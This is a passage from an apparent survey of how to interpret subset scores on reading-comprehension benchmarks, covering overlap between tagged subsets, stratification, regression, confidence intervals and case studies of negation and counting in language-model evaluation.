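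A tagger could also record separately whether a phenomenon appears in a question and whether answering the question requires understanding it. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) does something close to this for research papers. A language model assigns each paper to one or more of 14 areas of ability, and marks the evidence as strong if the ability is central to the study and weak if it appears only indirectly. With similar labels on questions, a developer could compare a system's score on questions that require understanding negation with its score on questions that contain a "not" but don't require understanding it. If the two scores were equally low, negation would probably not be the cause.

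## Can the effects of overlapping subsets be separated?

Even when the tags are correct, a mistake in counting also lowers the negation score if the question has both tags. Researchers can sometimes work out which phenomenon caused the mistake, but they need more than the subset scores.

### Overlap in published tables

The CoQA study by Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci has 20,434 entries for 7,983 questions, and such overlap is not unusual. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tags 350 questions by the reasoning they require, and the tags' shares add up to 126%. If every question has at least one tag, at most 26% have more than one, but the total doesn't show which tags occur together.

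Their error analysis has the same gap. Of 100 wrong answers by their best model, 51 involved arithmetic, 30 counting, 23 background knowledge or common sense, and 6 coreference. Forty involved a combination of different kinds of reasoning. A reader can't tell how many of the 30 counting errors also involved arithmetic.

Scores on overlapping subsets do not average to the overall score. RoBERTa's 14 subset scores on CoQA have a plain average of 78.9 and an average weighted by subset size of 81.8, while its overall score is 81.2. The weighted average counts a question four times if it is in four subsets and leaves out any question that is in none.

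One weak subset can also pull down a larger one that contains it. RoBERTa scored 76.4 on the 972 questions that call for a number, almost 5 points below its overall score. Most of the 128 questions with an answer from 1 to 5 are probably among those 972, and RoBERTa scored only 40.1 on them. If all 128 are, its average on the other 844 was

(972 × 76.4 − 128 × 40.1) / 844 ≈ 81.9

which is slightly above its overall score. The table would then show one weakness twice, and RoBERTa would have had no general trouble with numbers.

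Adding the percentages for overlapping subsets counts some errors more than once. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) examined 2,089 errors by a small model on AddSent, a version of SQuAD whose passages include an extra, misleading sentence. Their ten linguistic patterns overlap, so the counts add up to 3,256, or 156% of the errors. They found negation in 40.4% of the errors and a wrongly chosen name or similar item in 29.9%, and report that the two together account for 70.3%. But 7.1% of the errors involve both, so the correct figure is 63.2%.

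More seriously, they counted the patterns only in errors, so negation may have been just as common in questions the model got right. They call negation the model's largest vulnerability, but when they later trained a larger model, a method aimed at negation raised exact match by only 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 for one aimed at names and other entities. This is weak evidence against their diagnosis, since the larger model had already been trained on AddSent questions.

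### A weakness that belongs to another tag

Overlap between subsets can make a system appear to have a weakness it doesn't have. In an invented example, a system is given 1,000 questions. It correctly answers 60% of those that require counting and 90% of the others, whether or not they contain negation.

| Question requires | Questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | 100 | 90 | 90% |
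| Counting only | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Neither | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |

The negation subset consists of the 100 questions with negation only and the 100 with both negation and counting. The system answers 150 of these 200 correctly, or 75%, compared with 84% overall. The 9-point gap arises because half of the negation questions require counting, compared with one in eight of the other questions.

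In this example, stratification separates the effect of negation from that of counting. It divides the questions into groups, or strata, that are alike in some respect, and compares only within each group. One stratum contains the questions that require counting, and the other contains the rest. The system scores 90% on the questions without counting and 60% on the counting questions, whether or not they contain negation.

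The same reasoning applies to the invented table at the start, where a system scored 86% overall, 62% on 150 counting questions and 80% on 120 negation questions. Its accuracy on questions without counting must have been about 90%. If about 44 of the negation questions also required counting, that overlap alone would lower the negation score to 80%. A developer would need to know how many questions involve both before deciding whether to work on negation.

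Stratification fails if the phenomena always occur together. If every negation question also required counting, the stratum without counting would have no negation questions to compare with the others. Zhou and colleagues checked their 18 difficulty scales for this problem and found only moderate correlations between them, so for any two abilities, some questions demand more of one than of the other.

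Stratifying is also difficult because the number of strata doubles with each tag. CoQA's 14 subsets allow 16,384 combinations, more than twice the number of questions. Many combinations are impossible, such as a gold answer that is both "yes" and "no", but most of the others would contain few questions or none.

### Logistic regression and interactions

Logistic regression estimates how several features together affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is correct. It uses odds, the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, and 60% to odds of 1.5.

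Let *p* be the probability of a correct answer. *N* is 1 if the question requires negation and 0 if it doesn't, and *C* does the same for counting. With natural logarithms, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bN* + *cC* + *dNC*

The product *NC* is 1 only when a question requires both. This is the interaction term, and its coefficient *d* measures whether negation has a different effect on counting questions than on other questions. For the invented system, the coefficients are:

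- *a* = log 9, or about 2.20, which describes questions that require neither
- *b* = 0, because negation alone changes nothing
- *c* = log 1.5 − log 9, or about −1.79, because counting divides the odds by 6
- *d* = 0, because negation makes no difference to counting questions either

Now suppose the system had scored 30% on the questions that require both, with everything else unchanged. Its score on the negation subset would be 60%. The regression would still give *b* = 0, but *d* would be about −1.25, meaning that negation lowers the score only on questions that also require counting. A regression without the interaction term would attribute part of this effect to negation in general, even on questions without counting, where negation has no effect.

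The interaction term measures differences in odds, not percentage points. Suppose that negation alone lowered accuracy from 90% to 80%, which divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.25. If negation also divided the odds on counting questions by 2.25, it would lower accuracy on them from 60% to 40%. The second drop is twice as large in percentage points, but the interaction term would be zero.

With only two tags, the regression gives the same information as the table of four groups. It is more useful with many tags, because researchers can include only the interactions they care about. A model with 14 tags and all their pairs has 106 coefficients, while a full table would have 16,384 groups. The model assumes that the omitted interactions don't matter. It also can't adjust for confounds that nobody has recorded, such as passage length.

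*Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) applies this approach to several features of Swahili texts, including the slang Sheng. It uses linear regression because the errors vary in degree, and reports interactions between features as well as their individual effects.

### Predicting which SQuAD questions models get wrong

Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, used logistic regression to test explanations for errors. They worried that people who read a sample of wrong answers tend to blame whatever they themselves found difficult. They therefore required an explanation to fit the failures better than the successes.

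They collected the answers of six systems, two versions each of three neural models, to 10,570 SQuAD questions. They called a question easy if all six systems matched a gold answer exactly (56% of questions) and hard if no system's answer overlapped with a gold answer (4%). They then read examples, mostly hard ones, and came up with possible explanations for the difficulty. They turned each explanation into a feature that a program could measure and checked whether it helped to tell easy questions from the others.

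They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen easy question higher than a randomly chosen question that isn't easy. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. They accepted a feature if it reached an AUC of 0.6 by itself or improved the classifier when added to the features already accepted.

| Features | AUC |
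|---|---|
| School grade level of the text | 0.53 |
| All measures of readability | 0.54 |
| Number of question words near the gold answer | 0.60 |
| Whether the gold answer is a name, date or similar item | 0.63 |
| Number of possible answers of the same type | 0.65 |
| Question words, answer type and competing answers together | 0.71 |
| The same, plus readability | 0.71 |

Readability had almost no predictive value, and adding it to the other features didn't help. A classifier that combined words from the question with the type of answer did better than one that used either alone, so each contributed something.

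Rondeau and Hazen inferred from these results that the systems first identify the type of answer a question needs and then choose the candidate of that type with the most question words nearby. In one case, the question is when the Super Bowl will use Roman numerals again, and the gold answer is "Super Bowl LI". All the systems chose the only date in the passage, which was when the league announced the change. Someone reading this error alone might have attributed it to a failure to follow the order of events.

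The classifier is far from a complete explanation. With an AUC of 0.71, it ranks a pair of questions wrongly 29% of the time. The researchers also trained and tested it on the same questions, which tends to inflate the result slightly, and the systems are long out of date. But applying the rule about successes would have revealed the main problem in the AddSent analysis eight years later.

### Estimating a hundred skills at once

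Recent studies extend the idea to many tags and many models. Their method, cognitive diagnosis, comes from educational testing. It starts with a table of the skills each question requires. A statistical model then estimates each test-taker's level in each skill and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the answers. If a language model fails a question that requires two skills, its answers to other questions help determine which skill it lacked.

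Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SkillEval* on the answers of 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions about mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. GPT-4o-mini listed the skills for each question, and a program merged similar ones into 100. Three annotators checked a sample of 780 tags, and for 83.6% of them a majority agreed that the question required the skill. They did not check whether any required skills were missing.

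The researchers also tested whether their estimates contain any skill-specific information. A strong model does well on most skills, so its estimated level in one skill will predict its accuracy on new questions even if the tags mean nothing. They therefore measured the correlation between level and accuracy after adjusting for other scores.

| Adjusted for | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 |
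| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 |

After the first adjustment, randomly reassigning the skill tags within each benchmark still gave a correlation of 0.22, so much of the 0.35 reflects which benchmark a question comes from. After the last adjustment, almost no correlation remained. The skills may still be real, because a skill that occurs mainly in one subtask can't be separated from that subtask's format, topic or difficulty. But for these benchmarks, 100 carefully estimated skills added almost nothing to a list of scores by subtask.

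Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models in a similar way. Abilities with fewer than 10 questions gave unreliable estimates. Nineteen abilities had more than 10 questions in each of three benchmarks, and for 14 of these, the estimates from every pair of benchmarks correlated above 0.5. Generally stronger models would rank higher on most abilities in every benchmark even if the method had failed to separate the abilities, so this agreement is weaker evidence of separation than it seems.

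Separating the effects this way depends on the table of skills. According to *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026), it is impractical for experts to keep making such tables by hand for benchmarks with thousands of varied questions. Any wrong tag also distorts the estimates for the skills involved.

### Four examples of negation with a quantifier

Estimating an interaction between two phenomena requires enough questions that contain both. Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022) had difficulty meeting this requirement in *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks*, a study of quantifiers such as "most" and "more than three", mainly in natural language inference.

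Their evidence on quantifiers alone is reasonably good. In each of six English test sets, BERT scored lower on examples with a quantifier in the hypothesis than on the test set as a whole, by between 0.1 and 8.1 points. RoBERTa did worse with quantifiers in five of the six. Comparing scores within each test set is a form of stratification, so differences between the test sets can't explain these results.

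Cui and colleagues also examined whether negation makes quantifiers harder. XNLI, a benchmark of about 5,000 examples translated into several languages, has 499 quantifiers in its hypotheses, but only four examples combine one with a negation. The model mBERT got two of the four right in English, one each in Chinese, German, Vietnamese and Arabic, and none in Spanish. The researchers say four cases are too few, but still conclude that models have evident difficulty with such combinations, especially across languages, although the English and Spanish results differ by only two answers.

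They also built a test set, GQNLI, with 300 examples and 485 quantifier tags. When they split the examples with negation by type of quantifier, the groups had between 3 and 18 cases, and many scores were 0% or 100%. One model, DeBERTa, got all three cases with "between" right after two kinds of training and all three wrong after a third kind. Those cases may be three versions of one example, because the researchers wrote 100 examples and made the rest by substitutions such as "cats" for "dogs".

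The totals don't suggest that negation adds difficulty either. Of the 11 trained models the researchers tested, 10 scored higher on the GQNLI examples with negation than on the whole set. But the researchers had selected examples that were hard for RoBERTa, so we can't infer much about ordinary text from either result.

### Small subsets and false alarms

Even without overlap, a subset score is only an estimate of how a system would do on more questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples of questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual formula is

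*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a score of 40% on 128 questions, the standard error is about 0.043, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 8.5 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. The formula assumes each answer is either right or wrong, so the true margin for F1 is usually somewhat smaller.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against this formula for fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a system answers all 20 questions in a subset correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval is about 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and about 15% to 85% for two out of four, the English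 result on XNLI.

Reading comprehension has a further complication because several questions often share a passage. DROP has about 16 questions per passage. A system that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong, so 160 questions on 10 passages provide less information than 160 questions on 160 passages. The usual formula for confidence intervals can be corrected for the correlation between answers within a passage, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected formula also gives poor intervals when there are few questions. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own difficulty.

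Comparisons between subsets are less certain than single scores. In the invented example, the system scored 90% on both the 100 questions with only negation and the 700 with neither negation nor counting. By the usual formula, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points either way. For the difference between the 100 counting questions with negation and the 100 without, it is about 14 points. So even 1,000 questions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of negation on counting.

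The number of comparisons matters too. Suppose that a system is equally good at everything, and researchers test 14 subsets for a difference from the rest, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Overlap makes the tests dependent, so the exact figure will differ. The average number of false alarms is still 0.7, but false alarms tend to occur together when subsets overlap, so two or three weak scores may seem to confirm one another.

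The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests and works whether or not the subsets overlap. With 14 tests, each must meet a threshold of about 0.36%, and the margin widens from 1.96 to 2.91 times the standard error. On CoQA, RoBERTa's low score on answers from 1 to 5 easily passes this test. Its score on negation also passes, since it is 8.3 points below the overall score and the margin is about 6.2. Its score on surprising names is only 2.6 points below, which is within even the uncorrected margin of 3.9.

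Arda and colleagues used the correction when they compared 81 language models with versions trained to follow instructions. The average estimated level differed by more than 0.01 in 74 of the 100 skills, but only 14 differences were significant after the correction. However, the correction can hide real but modest weaknesses. Researchers can limit this by naming a few subsets in advance, or by looking for weak subsets in one half of the questions and testing them in the other.

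### What a readable table should report

A note beneath a table can prevent some misreadings. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search the web, breaks down failures by language and warns that each language has different questions, so the rates don't isolate language ability. To let readers check for overlap and chance as well, a table of subset scores should include:

- the number of questions in each subset, and the number of passages they come from
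- the number of questions that each pair of tags has in common
- the score on questions with the tag and on those without it, each with a confidence interval
- separate scores for one tag, the other, both and neither, wherever two weak subsets overlap heavily
- the number of subsets the researchers examined, including any they left out

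## Negation

To answer a question that involves negation, a reader has to find the cue, work out its scope and draw the right conclusion. The cue is the word or part of a word that negates, such as "not", "never" or "without". The scope is the part of the sentence that the cue applies to. For example, "The Plover did not stop because of the wind" can mean that the boat kept going or that it stopped for another reason, depending on the scope of "not".

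*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) gives examples in which a reader could notice the "not" and still misjudge what it applies to or what follows from it. In "Not the first time that they pulled that off", the negation applies only to "the first time", so they did pull it off. "A man owns a dog" entails that he owns an animal, but "A man does not own a dog" doesn't entail that he owns no animal, since he may have a cat.

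Prefixes such as "un-", "in-" and "il-" also negate, but only the word they are attached to. Someone can be not happy without being unhappy, and "not unattractive" doesn't mean "attractive". Prefixes also make negation harder to tag by word list, since a search for words beginning with "un" will find "uncle" and "under" as well as "uninsured".

### CondaQA

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a reading-comprehension benchmark with 14,182 questions about 1,289 Wikipedia passages that each contain a negation. The passages use 219 negation cues, including prefixes, phrases such as "in the absence of" and rare words such as "lest". The test set has 75 cues that never occur in the training set, so a model can't do well just by memorising the cues it was trained on.

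Crowdworkers rewrote each passage in three ways:

- A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning, for example by changing "an uncommon form" of tetanus to "a rare form".
- A scope edit changes what the negation applies to. One original passage reports that both selling alcohol and transporting it became illegal during the coronavirus outbreak. In the edited version, selling it became illegal but transporting it remained legal.
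- An affirmative edit removes the negation.

The crowdworkers also wrote at least three questions about what follows from the negated statement, and answered them for all four versions of the passage. In one passage, a historian believes that Disraeli could not accept his middle-class birth. The question is whether a biography exploring his middle-class upbringing would have flattered him, and the answer is no. A model could get this wrong because it misread "not" or because it lacks common sense about vanity.

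The consistency score is calculated as it is for contrast sets. It helps to separate these causes because the four versions of a passage often require much the same common sense. The last three columns of the table show how often a reader answered correctly for both the original passage and one edited version.

| Reader | Accuracy | All four versions | Original and paraphrase | Original and scope edit | Original and affirmative edit |
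|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 47.8% | 1.4% | 51.5% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| BERT, trained on CondaQA | 46.3% | 2.2% | 44.2% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| InstructGPT, given a few examples | 60.9% | 20.3% | 63.9% | 36.4% | 34.0% |
| The same, reasoning before it answers | 66.3% | 27.3% | 64.3% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA | 73.3% | 42.2% | 72.8% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| People | 91.9% | 81.6% | 93.7% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

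The best model was about 19 points behind people in accuracy and about 39 points behind in consistency. One would expect a consistency gap of about that size from the accuracy gap. If errors fell at random, the model's accuracy of 73.3% would give a consistency of about 29%, and people's 91.9% would give about 71%, a gap of 42 points.

The human scores are also somewhat inflated. Ravichander and colleagues kept most test questions only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer, and then calculated human accuracy from those same answers, so human accuracy on these questions could not have been below 80%.

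The differences between the edits are better evidence about negation. The best model scores 17 points lower on scope edits than on paraphrases, and humans score 7 points lower, so new wording alone doesn't explain the model's errors. Paraphrases are a lenient comparison, though, because a model that ignores an edit will still pass if the answer stays the same.

Ravichander and colleagues split the scope edits according to whether they changed the answer. Among questions the best model had answered correctly for the original passage, it was also right after 91.0% of the scope edits that left the answer unchanged, but after only 63.2% of those that changed it. In 1,080 pairs where removing the negation changes the correct answer, the model changed its own answer 43.5% of the time. It often seems to have relied on the general topic of the passage rather than on exactly what was negated.

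These models are long out of date, but CondaQA is still in use. Rezaei and Blanco used it to measure the effect of extra training, and *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) uses it to test large language models without giving them any examples.

### Did larger models do worse?

In 2023, it seemed possible that larger models would handle negation no better than smaller ones, or even worse. Truong and colleagues tested models of up to 175 billion parameters, though most had fewer than 7 billion. In one test, the model had to continue a sentence such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and the researchers counted how often it gave a wrong word such as "painkiller". The larger GPT-Neo models made this mistake more often than the smaller ones.

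Larger models may have done worse because they had learned more facts. A small model that hasn't learned to associate ibuprofen with painkillers will rarely write "painkiller", whether or not it handles "isn't" correctly. Truong and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text.

On natural language inference with negation, model size made almost no difference, and most models did worse than random guessing. The exceptions were instruction-tuned models. Today's assistants are all instruction-tuned, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to how they handle negation.

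A more lasting observation is that the models tended to repeat a positive answer from the prompt even when completing a negated sentence. When the prompt first stated that something is a type of medicine, they became much more likely to complete "isn't a type of" with "medicine".

### Repeating the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested newer models for this kind of repetition. They took questions from six benchmarks and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each. For example, "What is the capital of India?" became "What is not the capital of India?", for which any city other than New Delhi is an acceptable answer. They had 105,048 pairs after filtering and used about half of them for testing.

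The researchers asked each question separately and considered only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. A language model judged whether the answer to the negated question meant the same as the first answer. Three of the researchers checked 240 examples and agreed with these judgments 98% of the time on whether the model had repeated its answer.

The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. The table shows four of them. PopQA and RippleEdits test factual knowledge, while PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds test reasoning about invented worlds, which is closer to reading comprehension. The average also includes two benchmarks with images, except for Llama, which accepts only text.

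| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Repeated, average | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 56.7% | 86.5% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 31.8% | 55.2% | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 44.7% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 33.7% | 49.0% | 33.0% | 65.1% |

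When a model did change its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. So the models usually identified the type of answer the question required.

In the Gemma 3 family, the rate at which models repeated themselves fell with size, from 60.9% with 4 billion parameters to 52.6% with 12 billion and 37.4% with 27 billion. This is the opposite of the trend in 2023. But Gemma 3 27B did better than GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, even though both answered more of the original questions correctly. This order would be surprising if the test measured only the ability to understand "not".

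Yoon and colleagues do not report whether thinking was enabled, which makes the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 harder to interpret. A model that repeats "Madrid" when it must answer immediately might process the "not" correctly if it could reason first. Their analysis of the models' inner workings concerns the answer that forms directly after the prompt.

Two further patterns gave the researchers clues to the cause. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although the strength of this link varied between models. Models also tended to favour one answer to negated questions of a given type. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark where the comparison was possible, repetition was more common when the favoured answer was also the original one.

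### How a model may suppress an answer

To explain these patterns, Yoon and colleagues traced how the "not" affects the model's internal computation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B and began with cases where it answered the negated question successfully. The negation first affects how the model processes words such as "the capital of", and then reaches the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Three things happen there:

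1. Some attention heads, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, turn away from "Spain". This weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
2. Other heads draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the category of cities.
3. A small group of neurons favours a particular city, such as Paris. They tend to favour similar cities whichever capital the model has to avoid.

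On this account, the model reduces the support for "Madrid" and raises the support for a favoured answer, rather than using "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. It repeats the original answer if the suppression is too weak or if the favoured answer is the one it should avoid.

One attention head normally gave 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain". This fell to 8.6% when the model handled the negation successfully, but when the model repeated itself, it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. To test whether this weaker suppression helped cause the repetition, the researchers strengthened it in 606 cases where the model had repeated itself. The repetition rate fell from 100% to 57.6%, while changing random parts of the model had much less effect.

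The mechanism therefore exists, at least in this model, but more than half of the failures remained after the intervention. The link with confidence also remains unexplained. If confident answers are harder to suppress because the model retrieves them more strongly, the retrieval paths should support the original answer more in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues did not find this difference in any of the four models they examined, and in Gemma 3 4B it was reversed. These models have between 4 and 12 billion parameters, so GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 may work differently.

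Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (May 2026) offer a different explanation in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They found that two open models contain parts that process negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts and overrides them. Disabling the attention components responsible greatly improved accuracy on negated questions. In this account the correction can be adequate but overridden, whereas Yoon's team thinks it is often too weak. Under either explanation, a model that fails still has some of the mechanisms for processing negation, so it probably doesn't lack the ability completely.

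Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its answer more strongly when it had been more confident. They trained it only on PopQA questions, but the rate of changed answers on the other five benchmarks rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with almost no loss of general ability. Their breakdown by favourite answer is hard to reconcile with the 85.0% figure, since the two groups that make up the total have rates of only 67.1% and 40.2%.

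A model trained in the ordinary way on alternative answers scored about as well, at 86.5%, but it had learned to fall back on a small set of answers. When the answer it gave most often was also the original answer, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time. Like the model that learned to ignore any sentence containing "almost", it could score highly on a negation test without much understanding of negation.

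### Who would ask what is not the capital of Spain?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", because almost anything would be a correct answer. Someone who received it in a message might well assume that the "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". The same problem arose with the malformed SQuAD 2.0 question about income inequality in Bahrain.

Yoon and colleagues' checks on their questions don't remove this worry. They had a language model reject questions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning, but told it to ignore whether anyone would naturally ask them. They also didn't have people answer the negated questions. Without a human score, one can't tell how many of the repetitions are failures and how many are reasonable guesses about what the user meant.

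The link with confidence also fits this objection, since the more confident a model is about what the user wanted, the more reasonable it may seem to treat the "not" as a mistake.

But the objection probably doesn't explain everything. RippleEdits uses sentences to complete instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Completing this one with "association football player" makes it false, whereas almost any other job makes it true. All eight models repeated themselves more here than on PopQA, although the difference was small for Qwen3.5-9B. If odd questions were the whole problem, they should have repeated themselves less. The two benchmarks also cover different facts, so the comparison is not controlled.

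### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

A study of prefixes shows how much the interpretation of a question can matter. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (July 2026) gave 29 models short premises such as "Savir must be at the party", then asked whether it was "incorrect" or "not correct" that Savir would probably be there. Taken literally, the two questions have the same answer.

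The models were right 52.3% of the time with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% of the time with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 78.1% to 20.8%. Four small models did slightly better with "not".

Guessing would give about 50%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 17.5% means that it usually gave the opposite of the literal answer. In English, "Is it not correct that he will be there?" often invites agreement, much like "Surely he will be there?" A person who took it that way would also answer "yes", as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 84.5% of the time. Because of this ambiguity, which Hasan and colleagues recognise, the results do not show that these models understand prefixes but not the word "not".

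Their unambiguous questions provide better evidence of a real difficulty. Across all the models, accuracy was 71.0% on questions beginning "Is it true that" and 58.4% on those beginning "Is it false that". Some of this drop may come from a preference for one answer, since many of the models said "yes" or "no" far too often whatever the question. The researchers turned thinking off or down wherever they could, so the results apply to quick answers.

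### Negation combined with something else

Outside such artificial pairs, negation usually comes with other demands. *SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on long collections of scientific articles, reports results on 132 questions with negation. The best of 13 models, o4-mini, answered 18.9% of them correctly. Negation may not be the only cause of this low score, because 94 of the 132 questions also require working out relations between articles, such as how many articles are cited by others but do not cite any others themselves. On these 94 questions, o4-mini scored 5.3%, and none of the 13 models exceeded 6.4%.

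o4-mini did better on the other 38 questions. According to the published table, it was right on 9 of the 15 that involve calculating a total or similar figure, 6 of the 12 that involve sorting, and none of the 11 that only involve selecting items. The table seems to contain an error, because these numbers and the 5 correct answers on relations add up to 20, while 18.9% of 132 is 25. The missing five probably belong to the 11 selection questions, where every model's score is listed as zero. If so, o4-mini was right on 20 of the 38 (53%); if not, it was right on 15 (39%). Its score on all questions with texts of up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) was 46.5%, so negation without relations may not have been especially hard for it.

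Negation may still make questions about relations harder. After training on SciTrek, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 30.4% on all questions about relations but 10.6% on those with negation. Because both scores concern relations, this comparison removes part of the confound, but the questions with negation may also combine more conditions, as the example about citations does. Li and colleagues also inspected 19 of the questions about relations and found 3 to be ambiguous.

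Negation within negation is more clearly difficult. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.4 without thinking on different versions of the same questions, using passive rewording as a control. The model was consistent across all versions of a question in only 50% of cases with nested negation, compared with 84% for the next hardest category, errors in reasoning with "if". Asking the model to reason step by step left its overall consistency unchanged at 86.6%. Turning thinking on helped with nested negation, but a severe drop on questions about quantifiers cancelled out the gain in the overall score.

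### When the meaning of "not" is specified

A reader may also need to know what justifies a negative conclusion. If a passenger list doesn't include someone's name, a clerk may conclude that the person was not on board, while a detective may leave the question open. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (September 2026) tested whether models can follow a stated rule for such cases.

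Their puzzles contain circular rules. In a simple one, *e* is true if *f* is not, and *f* is true if *e* is not. There are two consistent solutions, one where only *e* is true and one where only *f* is. Whether *e* is true depends on the rule in force:

- If a statement has to be true in at least one solution, the answer is yes.
- If it has to be true in every solution, the answer is no.
- Under a rule that allows a third value for statements with no independent support, the answer is undefined.
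- If a program tries to prove *e* and treats failure as falsehood, it goes round in circles and never finishes.

Logic programs computed the gold answers, so errors in them are unlikely. With the rule stated in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly. The older o4-mini scored between 81% and 100% depending on the rule, and three open models scored between 31% and 74%. When Bao and colleagues reordered the statements, the open models changed their answers in more than half of the cases, while the two leading models almost never changed theirs. The main test used puzzles of only one size, so the perfect scores may not extend to more complicated puzzles.

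Claude Sonnet 5 applied four technical meanings of "not" without a mistake in the puzzles, yet repeated its original answer to about 40% of the negated questions in the test by Yoon's team. A general inability to process negation can't explain both results. In the puzzles, the prompt defined what "not" meant, the model had no familiar answer to override, and its responses included written reasoning. Any of these differences could explain the higher score, and neither study varied them one at a time.

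For the leading models of 2026, this favours the third reading, that the cause of a low score on negation can't be identified without a controlled comparison. The other two readings each explain part of the evidence. Some test questions invite an answer the researchers count as wrong, and the results on nested negation suggest a real weakness when a model answers without thinking. For the models of 2022, a missing ability is a more plausible explanation, since they failed on ordinary passages when the scope of a negation changed. A better test of today's models would use requests that people actually make, such as "Name a Spanish city that is not the capital", with thinking on and off, and compare the results with human answers.

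## Counting and arithmetic

Counting and arithmetic became standard subsets with DROP, which Dua and colleagues published in 2019. By then, models had already matched human scores on SQuAD. Dua and colleagues wanted questions, such as how many years passed between two events, that a system couldn't answer by finding one matching phrase. The best extractive model they tested had an F1 of 32.7, while the researchers scored 96.4 on a sample of 560 questions.

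Much of that gap came from limits on the kinds of answer that models of the time could give, so it is not strong evidence that they could not count or calculate.

### Questions written against a live model

Dua and colleagues chose Wikipedia passages full of numbers, especially history articles and summaries of American football games. Crowdworkers saw five passages at a time and wrote at least 12 questions about them. The model BiDAF tried to answer each question as they wrote, and they could submit only the ones it got wrong. This produced 96,567 questions.

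Because BiDAF is extractive, a worker could always get past the filter by asking for a number that wasn't in the passage, however easy the question. When the researchers later trained extractive models on DROP, they had to leave out 45% of the training questions because no span of the passage matched the gold answer.

They tagged 350 questions by hand, some of them more than once.

| What the question requires | Share | What one question asks |
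|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far a painting's price exceeded its $12 million estimate |
| Selection | 19.4% | Which of two named people was the professor who helped to produce a play |
| Comparison | 18.2% | Whether Charles travelled first to Castile or to Barcelona |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker made the most field goals |
| Sorting | 11.7% | The same question about kickers |
| Addition | 11.7% | The date of the day after 2 March 1992 |
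| Several answers | 6.0% | The three villages where people died |
| Coreference | 3.7% | How long after his marriage James Douglas inherited a title |
| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | How many of 60,000 adherents remained after a fall of 75% |
| Other | 6.8% | What "AFR" stands for |

The counting question about kickers has a name as its answer, while the "how many years" question about James Douglas requires subtraction. A breakdown by answer type therefore differs from a breakdown by phenomenon, though published DROP results usually give only the first.

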